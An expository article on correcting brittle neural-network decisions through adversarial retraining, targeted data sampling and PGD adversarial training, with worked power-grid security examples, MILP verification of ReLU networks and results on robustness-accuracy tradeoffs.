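# Retraining on Adversarial and Better-Chosen Data to Correct Brittle Neural Network Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems

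## Brittle decisions and the argument for retraining

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Engineers use them to make or support decisions where a mistake can hurt people or cut off a service, such as whether a power grid would survive the loss of a line, whether a scan shows disease, or how a car should move. A network can get nearly all of its test examples right and still give wrong answers in small or rarely encountered parts of its input space. Its decision is brittle where a small or unusual change to the input that should make no difference turns a right answer into a wrong one.

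Two remedies change the training data. Engineers can search for inputs that fool the network, label them correctly and retrain the network on them. They can also collect data that better represents dangerous states, which ordinary records seldom contain. The reasoning behind both remedies is simple but depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### How a network learns a boundary

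In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained networks to classify operating points of a small standard test grid, with three generators and a wind farm, as safe or unsafe. An operating point lists how much each unit produces or consumes. It is safe if the grid stays within its generator and line limits after the outage of any one of six transmission lines. With the wind power and the one variable load fixed at 40% of their range, the only remaining inputs are the outputs of generators 2 and 3. Each operating point can then be plotted as a dot in a square, with one output on each axis, and the square has a safe region and an unsafe region.

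The true boundary is the curve where the correct answer changes from safe to unsafe. Here physics determines it, and an engineer can run a power-flow calculation to find which side a dot is on. For images, human judgement determines it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) represent this judgement as an oracle, a function that gives every input its true label or marks it as impossible to label. Training uses only a finite set of labelled dots, without access to the curve itself.

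For each dot the network computes two numbers, $y_1$ for safe and $y_2$ for unsafe, and the larger one decides (a tie counts as unsafe). The line where $y_1 = y_2$ is the network's decision boundary. The weights start out random, and so does this line. Training then feeds in labelled dots, converts the two outputs into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1}+e^{y_2}},$$

and computes a loss of $-\log p$ for the correct class. The loss is near zero when almost all the probability sits on the right answer, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss; the procedure shifts all the weights a little that way and repeats. In the square, a dot on the wrong side pulls the decision boundary towards itself until the line has passed over it.

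The loss does not specify where the decision boundary should run between training points. The learned boundary cannot be far from the true one where points are dense on both sides. Where points are sparse, many different boundaries fit the data equally well, and training produces one of them for reasons unrelated to the physics of the grid.

### What test accuracy leaves out

The usual check is to hold back part of the data, 15% in this case, and count how often the trained network classifies it correctly. The grid network scored 98.3%. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis drew 1,000 new dots in the square, the misclassified ones were along the true boundary, where an operator running the grid near its limits most needs a correct answer. Test accuracy weights each region by the number of test dots in it. If a region holds one test dot in 10,000, the network can be wrong throughout that region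 and its accuracy will fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Errors in a region with no test dots don't lower test accuracy at all.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a highly accurate network can still be unreliable. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, a task with an exactly known answer. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new random points. A directed search, which moved a point along its own sphere in whatever direction raised the loss, still found errors. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

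Geometry explains much of this. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any sizeable patch of it, so a small set of errors can be close to almost every point on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this expression is about 0.1.

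The training objective also contributes to this brittleness. The same group started a simpler network from a perfect solution and trained it as usual. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

The flat square is misleading on this one point, because in two dimensions a misclassified sliver is close only to the points around it. The search on the spheres found no errors below 100 dimensions. It is also uncertain how well spheres represent real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that real images do not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

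### Three cases in the square

Suppose the network correctly classifies a dot as unsafe, but its answer flips to safe when the output of generator 2 is lowered by 1% of its range, even though the power-flow calculation shows that the grid is still unsafe. The network's decision boundary has a dent at that spot which the true boundary lacks. If someone found this change by deliberate search, the new dot is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for modified inputs that resemble the original but alter the model's prediction to suit an attacker, and calls the attack itself evasion. The searcher need not be hostile, since an engineer testing the network before installation runs the same search.

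Now suppose the 1% change really does make the grid safe. The dot has crossed the true boundary, so the network's answer should change. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore recompute the correct class of every candidate before they count it as adversarial. If the network's answer stays the same, the network is making the opposite error of being too insensitive. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly insensitive networks still classify it as a 3.

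An error can also occur without any perturbation. Suppose the training data held almost no dots with both generators near their maximum, and the network's decision boundary in that corner is far from the true one. If the grid reaches that corner one unusual evening, the network wrongly answers "safe", which is an error in a rare safety-relevant state. Nobody chose the input, and the nearest training dot may be so far away that no test of small changes around known dots would have reached it. Thin data can also make errors under perturbation more likely. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions, which have too few samples to be characterised accurately.

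### Robust accuracy and the perturbation budget

To measure brittleness, researchers first set a limit on how much an input may change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Under the most common measure, the maximum norm, each input value may move by at most ε, so the permitted inputs form a small box around a dot in the square. With generator outputs scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets both outputs move at once by up to 1% of their range. Other measures limit the straight-line distance or the number of input values that change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a small ε by the precision of the sensor. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them.

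Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of the box:

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $\Delta$ the change. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. An estimate from attacks can only err on the flattering side, because a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. A proof can settle the matter for a given box.

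The definition assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the box. This is false for a dot closer than ε to the true boundary, where even a perfect network would count as failing. Tramèr and colleagues showed the effect of too large a budget on a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). They changed images within that budget so that people read a different digit. The guarantee still held, so the network often kept its original answer when the correct one had changed. It agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images produced by an algorithm and 12% of those the researchers made by hand.

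Reducing ε does not fully solve this, because inputs lie at different distances from the true boundary, so any single ε will be too small for some and too large for others. The same paper proves that constructing a distance measure that always respects the true boundary is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure behavior in the empty corner of the square, because it averages over boxes around test inputs and there are no test inputs there. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accordingly treat robustness within a norm budget as necessary but not sufficient. They add that even this "toy" problem remains "largely unsolved".

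### The first reports

People were evading classifiers well before deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the history to spam filters, which senders got past by adding characters to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them that name. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. On handwritten digits, alterations with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51% even though the digits were hardly readable. They suggested that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an example seldom hits.

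A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues disputed the idea that these errors lie in isolated pockets. In a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With enough inputs, many invisible changes therefore add up to a large change in the output. If they are right, errors fill broad regions of input space, and the same direction of change works for many different images. Retraining could then repair many inputs at once by correcting a shared direction, whereas isolated pockets would need to be fixed one at a time.

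Both groups immediately tried training on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data and brought a small digit-recognition network's error on ordinary test data below 1.2%. The error was 1.6% with only a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues generated their examples with a fast one-step attack. Training on them cut the error rate on inputs from that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. This was a lenient test because it used the same kind of attack as the training.

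### Search and sampling

Adversarial retraining adds the examples that a search has found, with correct labels, to the training set and trains the network again, once or in rounds. Adversarial training, in the strict sense, generates new examples at every training step. The second remedy improves coverage, the degree to which the data contains the states, and combinations of states, that the system will meet and that matter for safety. In the square, the two remedies can look identical afterwards, because both add labelled dots where the decision boundary was wrong and so move the line. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis list both as ways to improve the same grid network, using either adversarial examples or a dataset that describes the security boundary in more detail.

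Retraining methods differ in where their new examples come from. A search targets one particular network and finds its weak spots directly, but the examples may become less effective once the weights change. Sampling from the world, or a simulator of it, doesn't depend on the network. The samples show what the system will actually face and remain just as useful for any later model, but they land in small regions where the network errs only by luck. Random noise is a poor substitute for search because random changes mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on randomly perturbed digits, error on adversarial examples stayed between 86% and 90%.

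Some weak spots evidently come from the task or the training method rather than from a single set of weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data. Adversarial examples made against one network, with their perturbations slightly enlarged, fooled the other 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

### Five conditions

The argument for retraining is that correcting the decision boundary at known failures will make the network's decisions safer in general. This conclusion depends on five assumptions.

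1. Someone can find the failures. A solver can examine an entire box around a dot in the two-generator square. A chatbot accepts any text whatever, and no search gets through all of it.
2. Someone knows the correct answers. A power-flow calculation labels any dot in the square. For images, the usual shortcut is to copy the label of the unperturbed original, and the copy is wrong whenever the change has crossed the true boundary.
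3. The data and the model suffice to fit the corrected boundary. A model that can only draw one straight line cannot follow a curved boundary, however many dots it gets. A flexible model with three new dots in an empty corner can still draw the wrong curve through them.
4. The correction carries over to failures that nobody found. Training on one dot in a dent may smooth out the whole dent, or it may shift the line just past that dot and leave the operating point beside it misclassified.
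5. Nothing else becomes worse. A line that moves outward to take in a missed unsafe dot may take in safe ones too, and the operator then gets false alarms. With too large a budget, the network learns to ignore changes that matter.

An engineer can examine the search method and the source of the labels before retraining, but can only test afterwards whether the correction carries over to failures that were not used in training. Theory offers little help in predicting this. NIST observes that defences against attacks on machine learning tend to be empirical, and that developers adopt them because they appear to work in practice.

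## A worked case: retraining a power-grid security classifier

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis carried out a full round of adversarial retraining on their small grid network. Their solver could search an entire box around an operating point, and their simulator could label whatever the solver found. Few applications have both tools, so the study shows what retraining can achieve when failures are easy to find and label.

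### The screening task

The rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one line is an example of N-1 security. To check one operating point, an engineer runs a power-flow calculation for the intact grid and another for each possible outage. Wind and demand are uncertain, so engineers must check many operating points. On a test grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect), the full set of calculations took 0.22 seconds on average. A neural network's answer took 0.00007 seconds.

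Engineers would use such a network for screening and run detailed calculations only on the operating points it flags. Classifying an unsafe point as safe is therefore much worse than raising a false alarm, because engineers may never check that point, whereas a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary calculation.

The square described earlier showed only two of the network's four inputs. The other two are an uncertain load between 0 and 200 MW and the output of a wind farm between 0 and 300 MW. The researchers spread 10,000 operating points evenly over the four ranges and labelled them with a simplified "DC" calculation, which ignores losses and reactive power (the part of the flow that supports voltages but delivers no energy) and assumes fixed voltages. The labels are therefore correct for this approximate model of the grid.

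The network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. To make it easier to analyse, the researchers gradually set 80% of its weights to zero and retrained the rest, which lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. The pruned network misclassified 33 of the 1,500 test points, classifying 15 unsafe points as safe and 18 safe points as unsafe.

### Writing the network as linear constraints

Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $\hat z$ and passes on $z = \max(\hat z, 0)$. This function is called a ReLU, and its kink at zero is the only thing that stops the whole network from being linear. An integer variable can represent the kink exactly. Suppose $\hat z$ can never fall below $\hat z^{\min}$ or rise above $\hat z^{\max}$. The neuron is then equivalent to

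$$z \le \hat z - \hat z^{\min}(1-r), \quad z \ge \hat z, \quad z \le \hat z^{\max} r, \quad z \ge 0, \quad r \in \{0,1\}.$$

For a neuron whose $\hat z$ lies between −3 and 5, there are two cases. If $r = 0$, the last two inequalities force $z$ to be 0, and $z \ge \hat z$ then means $\hat z$ cannot be positive. If $r = 1$, the first two inequalities force $z$ to equal $\hat z$, which then cannot be negative. The binary variable $r$ therefore indicates whether the neuron is off (0) or on (1).

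With one such variable per neuron, the network becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The 150 neurons have $2^{150}$ conceivable on/off patterns, about $10^{45}$, but a solver can rule out many at once. It calculates the best value that a group of patterns could reach, and discards the group if that value cannot beat a solution it already has. This works better with tight limits on $\hat z$, which the researchers obtained by passing the lowest and highest possible inputs through the network layer by layer.

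To search around an operating point $x_{\text{ref}}$ that the network classifies as safe, the solver computes

$$\min_x \; y_1 - y_2 \quad \text{subject to the network's constraints and} \quad \|x - x_{\text{ref}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are again the outputs for safe and unsafe. If the minimum is positive, and the solver has run until it has shown that no lower value exists, this proves that the network classifies every point in the box as safe. If the minimum is zero or negative, the solver returns a point where the classification changes. For an operating point that the network classifies as unsafe, the solver minimises $y_2 - y_1$ instead.

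In a variant of the problem, the solver finds the smallest ε at which the classification changes, which gives the largest box with a constant classification. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis computed this box around the point where all four inputs are at their minimum. The pruned network classified every point as safe when each input was within the first 32.7% of its range. Dense sampling of the simulator put the real limit at 31.7%. The proof that the network's classification was constant throughout the box was valid, but that classification was wrong near the edge.

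Finding such boxes took 5.5 seconds on average for the unpruned network and 0.3 seconds for the pruned one. On a grid with 162 buses and a network of 400 neurons, the solver found no solution for the unpruned network within 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the pruned one. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only for networks that are small or that engineers have simplified.

### Errors and real crossings

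To separate adversarial examples from real crossings of the true boundary, the researchers ran the power-flow calculation on every point that the solver returned.

This procedure can miss errors because the solver returns only one point per box, the one where the network's output most favours the other class. If that point lies beyond the true boundary, the procedure counts the box as free of adversarial examples, even though another point inside it may be adversarial.

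The search also depends on a change in the network's answer. Suppose a safe operating point lies near the true boundary, and the network classifies the whole box around it as safe, including a strip that is unsafe. The solver then finds no change. It can find the strip only by starting from a nearby unsafe point that the network classifies correctly. The reported shares of adversarial examples are therefore lower bounds, and they may leave out some of the most dangerous errors.

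### One round of retraining

The researchers ran the search on all 8,500 training points and found 1,152 adversarial examples. They added these to the training data with correct labels and retrained the network. They did not use the 1,500 test points in the search or the retraining.

Accuracy on the test points rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with an adversarial example nearby fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at ε = 1% (from about 20 points to 10) and from 2.9% to 0.9% at ε = 10% (from about 44 points to 14). The paper's text gives ε = 1% for both comparisons, but its earlier account of the same network shows that the second used 10%.

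After retraining, the solver searched again against the new weights, so the results show more than resistance to old attacks. The number of unsafe points that the network called safe also fell from 15 to at most 8, so the improvement didn't come from trading other errors for this type. The paper doesn't split the remaining errors by type, but they make up 0.5% of 1,500 points, which is 7 or 8 points in total.

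Robust accuracy alone would not have shown most of this improvement. For budgets above 1%, the share of test points that kept their correct answer throughout the box was similar before and after retraining. Many of these boxes cross the true boundary, where a correct network has to change its answer. The researchers found the gain only by checking each change against the power-flow model.

The reason retraining worked is less clear. The 1,152 new points enlarged the training set by 14% and all lay near the network's decision boundary. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis reported no comparison with a network trained on 1,152 extra ordinary points, or on extra points near the boundary that the network already classified correctly. The improvement could have come from the search for errors or just from having more data near the boundary. They also reported only one round of retraining, though they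 expected further rounds to help.

The task was also small, with only four inputs. At that size, 8,500 points are about as dense as a grid of points with ten values per input. Matching that density with 29 inputs, as in the study's largest case, would take $10^{29}$ points.

### Grids that nobody retrained

The study includes three more cases, in which the researchers searched for adversarial examples but did not retrain. The 14-bus grid again had four inputs, but the labels came from a full power-flow calculation that includes voltages and losses. To be labeled safe, an operating point also had to be stable, meaning the grid would settle after a small disturbance. Only 1.36% of the 10,000 points were safe.

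The network scored 99.8% on this test set, where labelling every point unsafe would score 99.0%. It misclassified 3 of the 15 safe points and none of the 1,485 unsafe ones, so its errors were on the cautious side. The search found the same kind of error: lowering each input of one safe point by 0.5% of its range made the network wrongly classify it as unsafe. The training data explain this fairly well. The 10,000 points formed a regular lattice with ten values per input, so neighbouring values lay 11% of the range apart, and the network had to interpolate the boundary between them.

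On the 162-bus grid with the simplified DC calculation and 17 inputs, the pruned network got 17 of 3,000 test points wrong. Changing the inputs by up to 1% could alter its answer for fewer than 1% of test points. With changes of up to 10%, the researchers found adversarial examples for 129 test points.

The hardest case used the same grid with the full calculation, three wind farms and three uncertain loads, which gave 29 inputs. Random sampling of the whole input space failed to find safe points, so the researchers used a method from *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) that rules out unsafe regions in advance. The network was 90.5% accurate, misclassifying 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points as safe and 1,112 of 4,260 safe ones as unsafe. Besides these errors, the search found adversarial examples for 4.2%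 of test points at ε = 0.1% and for 31.6% at ε = 1%.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggested that retraining or denser sampling near the boundary could help here, given enough computing power. If the training points resemble the test points, a search at ε = 1% would return more than 30,000 adversarial examples. Labelling each one takes six power-flow calculations, one for the intact grid and one for each of five outages.

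More points alone may not be enough. The network classified only 91.3% of its training data correctly, which suggests that it was too small or too heavily pruned to follow the boundary through the points it already had. A larger network might fit them, but every extra neuron adds a binary variable, which slows the search for errors.

### Comparisons with ordinary extra data

Later work from the same university supplies some of the missing comparisons. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a simulated offshore wind hub in the North Sea. The networks again took four inputs, and they predicted the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die away, which had to stay above 3% after the loss of any one turbine. The researchers started with 625 simulated points and tested several ways of adding about 200 more.

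In network-informed sampling, the researchers interrupted training and ran the half-trained network on a million random inputs. They kept the inputs with predictions close to 3%, chose 200 of these and simulated them to obtain correct labels. In verification-informed sampling, they used a MILP solver, starting from the 16 corners of the input space, to find boxes in which the network's prediction stayed clearly on one side of the limit. They took the 200 new points from outside these boxes. They also trained networks on about twice and four times as many ordinary points. The table gives the mean squared error for damping ratios between 2.75% and 3.25%, averaged over 100 training runs with different starting weights.

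| How the ordinary points were drawn | 625 points | 625 + 200 verification-informed | 625 + 200 network-informed | 1,296 points | 2,401 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular lattice | 2.63 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Latin hypercube (even random spread) | 2.27 | 2.34 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Uniform random | 1.94 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 1.09 |

Near the limit, adding 200 network-informed points to the Latin hypercube set worked about as well as adding 671 ordinary ones. The 200 points did better than doubling the uniform set and worse than doubling the lattice. Over the whole input space, doubling the ordinary data gave a lower error in all three cases. Targeted points therefore reduced the number of simulations needed near the limit, but they did not replace sampling across the whole input space.

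The more rigorous method did worse because its boxes covered only about 40% of the input space. About 70% of its new points landed deep in the stable region, much as they would have with ordinary sampling. Because it added an equal number of nearly ordinary points, it can serve as a rough substitute for the comparison missing from the 2019 study. Network-informed sampling beat it on all three base sets. The evidence is not strong, because Stiasny and colleagues drew only one dataset for each random method and a few failed runs inflated the verification-informed averages.

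The researchers chose these 200 points for lying near the predicted limit, whether or not the network got them wrong, and adding them still improved the network. Some of the gain on the 9-bus grid may therefore have come from having more training points near the boundary. In two of the three cases, the group did even better without any new points, by training the network to match the simulator's slopes as well as its values. This reduced the error near the limit to 1.18 with the Latin hypercube set and 0.57 with the uniform set.

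Members of the same group also studied networks that predict solutions to optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within all limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used the mixed-integer encoding to compute the largest limit violation such a network could cause. It was on average 6.7 times, and up to 32.7 times, as large as the worst violation in the training and test data. They could reduce it by training on a wider range of inputs than the network would face in use.

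Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, fed these worst cases back into training. They paused training at regular intervals and used a solver to find the demand pattern that produced the largest violation of a generator limit. A second optimisation measured how far similarly large violations extended around that pattern, and they sampled new training points from the resulting cube. To save computing time, they did not calculate the optimal generator outputs for these points. Instead, the loss penalised the network wherever its predictions broke the power-flow equations or the limits.

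This experiment controlled for the amount of added data. One network received 2,000 targeted points during training, and the other received 2,000 extra random points before training began. The worst violations are measured in MVA, a unit of electrical power.

| Test grid | Worst violation with 2,000 random points | Worst violation with 2,000 targeted points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6.08 | 4.18 | 31% |
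| 57 buses | 1,280 | 304 | 76% |
| 118 buses | 1,879 | 600 | 68% |
| 162 buses | 7,552 | 5,212 | 31% |

The average error on unseen data also fell slightly on all four grids, so the improvement didn't make the classifier worse on ordinary cases. The cube around the worst case also shrank, from 5% to 1% of the nominal load at each node on the 57-bus grid, which suggests that the correction spread beyond the added points. With random points only, the worst violation on the 57-bus and 162-bus grids grew during training. In the sphere experiment, too, the worst case deteriorated while the average loss fell.

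This is better evidence for targeted retraining than the 2019 result, although Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis give one figure per grid and no spread across repeated runs. Even after the errors shrank, the worst remaining violation on the 162-bus grid was 43% of the system's maximum load, so an operator could not rely on that network without a separate check of its output.

### Training against a bound

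Adding points in batches doesn't establish how the network behaves between those points. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, had already proposed a training procedure that aims for both good average performance and the smallest possible worst-case violations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report that earlier attempts to include MILP-based verification in training needed several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step, which made them too slow for large networks.

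Their own method adds no adversarial examples. At each training step, it passes the full range of possible demands through the network and calculates an upper bound on the violation. The loss includes this bound, so training reduces it along with the average error. The bound covers demand patterns that nobody sampled, so the method doesn't depend on a correction spreading from one point to its neighbours. On grids of 57 to 793 buses, Giraud and colleagues report much smaller worst-case violations than in ordinary neural networks, and they could verify every operating limit after training.

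To check voltages and line currents in this way, the network has to predict the voltage at every bus, so that each limit is an explicit formula. A more compact network that predicts only generator settings needs a separate power-flow solver to compute the remaining values, and the calculation of limits cannot pass through that solver. Predicted voltages also do not balance supply and demand exactly, and the researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system.

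Other researchers use the retraining loop without the proof. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a network learns a condition that is supposed to guarantee stability. The procedure samples operating points that meet the condition and calculates whether they are stable. It adds any unstable points to the training set, along with more samples from around them. Training ends when neither this check nor a much larger final sample turns up a counterexample. The loop searches directly for the dangerous error, an unstable grid that the network accepts as stable. But finding no failures among 10,000 random points is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

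Networks for power grids were still brittle in 2026. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, attacked a network that predicts voltages and power flows on a 14-bus grid. Parker used optimisation to find inputs that caused errors of up to 0.08 per unit in voltage (8% of the reference value) and 3.7 per unit in reactive power. In one search, changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit from a training point was enough to produce an error of the required size. Parker did not retrain the network, but presents the results as a reason to develop robust training and rigorous verification for such models.

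## Adversarial training and its effect on the decision boundary

The grid studies added new points in one batch or in a few rounds. Adversarial training makes the search for adversarial examples part of every training step, so they always target the current weights. An exact solver is too slow for networks that classify photographs, which have thousands of inputs and often millions of weights. The search instead follows the slope of the loss, without proving that it has found the worst input in the box.

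### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss at the training points themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each point with the largest loss anywhere in the box around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\Delta,\,y)\Big],$$

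where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Problems of this form have a long history and go back to work that the statistician Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, almost no training input has an adversarial example within the budget.

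Adversarial training keeps the label $y$ fixed while the perturbation $\Delta$ varies, so if the true boundary crosses the box of allowed perturbations, training pushes the network towards a wrong answer for points on the far side. On a power grid, a simulator can supply the correct label, but for photographs the only protection is to keep ε small.

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on an input $x$ goes as follows.

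1. Start at a random point in the box around $x$.
2. Keep the weights fixed and calculate how the loss changes with each input value.
3. Move every input value by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the box, set it back to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss at the final point, using the label of $x$.

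In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the return to the box. Take an operating point on the two-generator square at (0.600, 0.400), with ε = 0.010 and $\alpha$ = 0.004. Suppose the random start is (0.604, 0.397) and the loss rises when the first output falls and the second rises. Three steps lead to (0.592, 0.409). A fourth would reach (0.588, 0.413), which is outside the box, so the projection returns the point to the corner (0.590, 0.410). The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step of size ε from $x$ itself.

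Step 6 relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that a weight change that lowers the loss at the point in the box where the loss is highest also lowers the maximum loss over the whole box. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact maximum, but ReLU networks don't have a smooth loss and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

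To check how good the search was, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places in the box, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find inputs with a much higher loss. They could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, which a mixed-integer solver would have found on a small network.

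### A more complicated boundary

A straight line can separate the points of two classes but still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. To classify every box correctly, the decision boundary has to bend around the corners, so robust classification needs a more flexible model than ordinary classification. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained small digit-recognition networks against PGD. The smallest gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

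Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the training attack took 7 steps of size 2. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training of the same architecture, and its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later benchmark records are higher, but at the time most competing defences had failed entirely. On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

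### The linear case

For a linear classifier, pencil and paper can solve the inner maximum. Let the classes be $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the classifier answer with the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right. A change $\Delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\Delta$ to the margin. Each $\Delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the most harmful choice is $\Delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The worst-case margin is therefore

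$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. One sign step reaches this worst case exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from each margin. L1 regularization, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting, instead adds a similar penalty to the loss. When the model classifies a point correctly by a large margin, the subtracted term hardly affects the loss on that point, whereas the added penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

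### What robustness can cost

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear example to show that robustness and accuracy can conflict. One feature equals the true class, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Many other features, say 1,000, are each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the true class. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.032$. Its mean of 0.1 is therefore more than three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

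An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1, and a classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.8. Its sign doesn't change, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time. This agrees with the formula, since both classifiers have $\|w\|_1=1$ and so lose 0.2 of their margin. Adversarial training therefore makes the model stop relying on the weak features, and accuracy on unaltered data falls from 99.9% to 95%.

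Any accurate classifier is vulnerable to this attack. After the attack, a typical input has a first feature that points to its true class and weak features that point to the other. Unaltered inputs from the other class look exactly the same when their first feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of them. A classifier that is 99% accurate can misclassify at most a fifth of these unaltered inputs, so it misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier with error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ when the first feature is right 95% of the time. More training data can't raise this bound, because it holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

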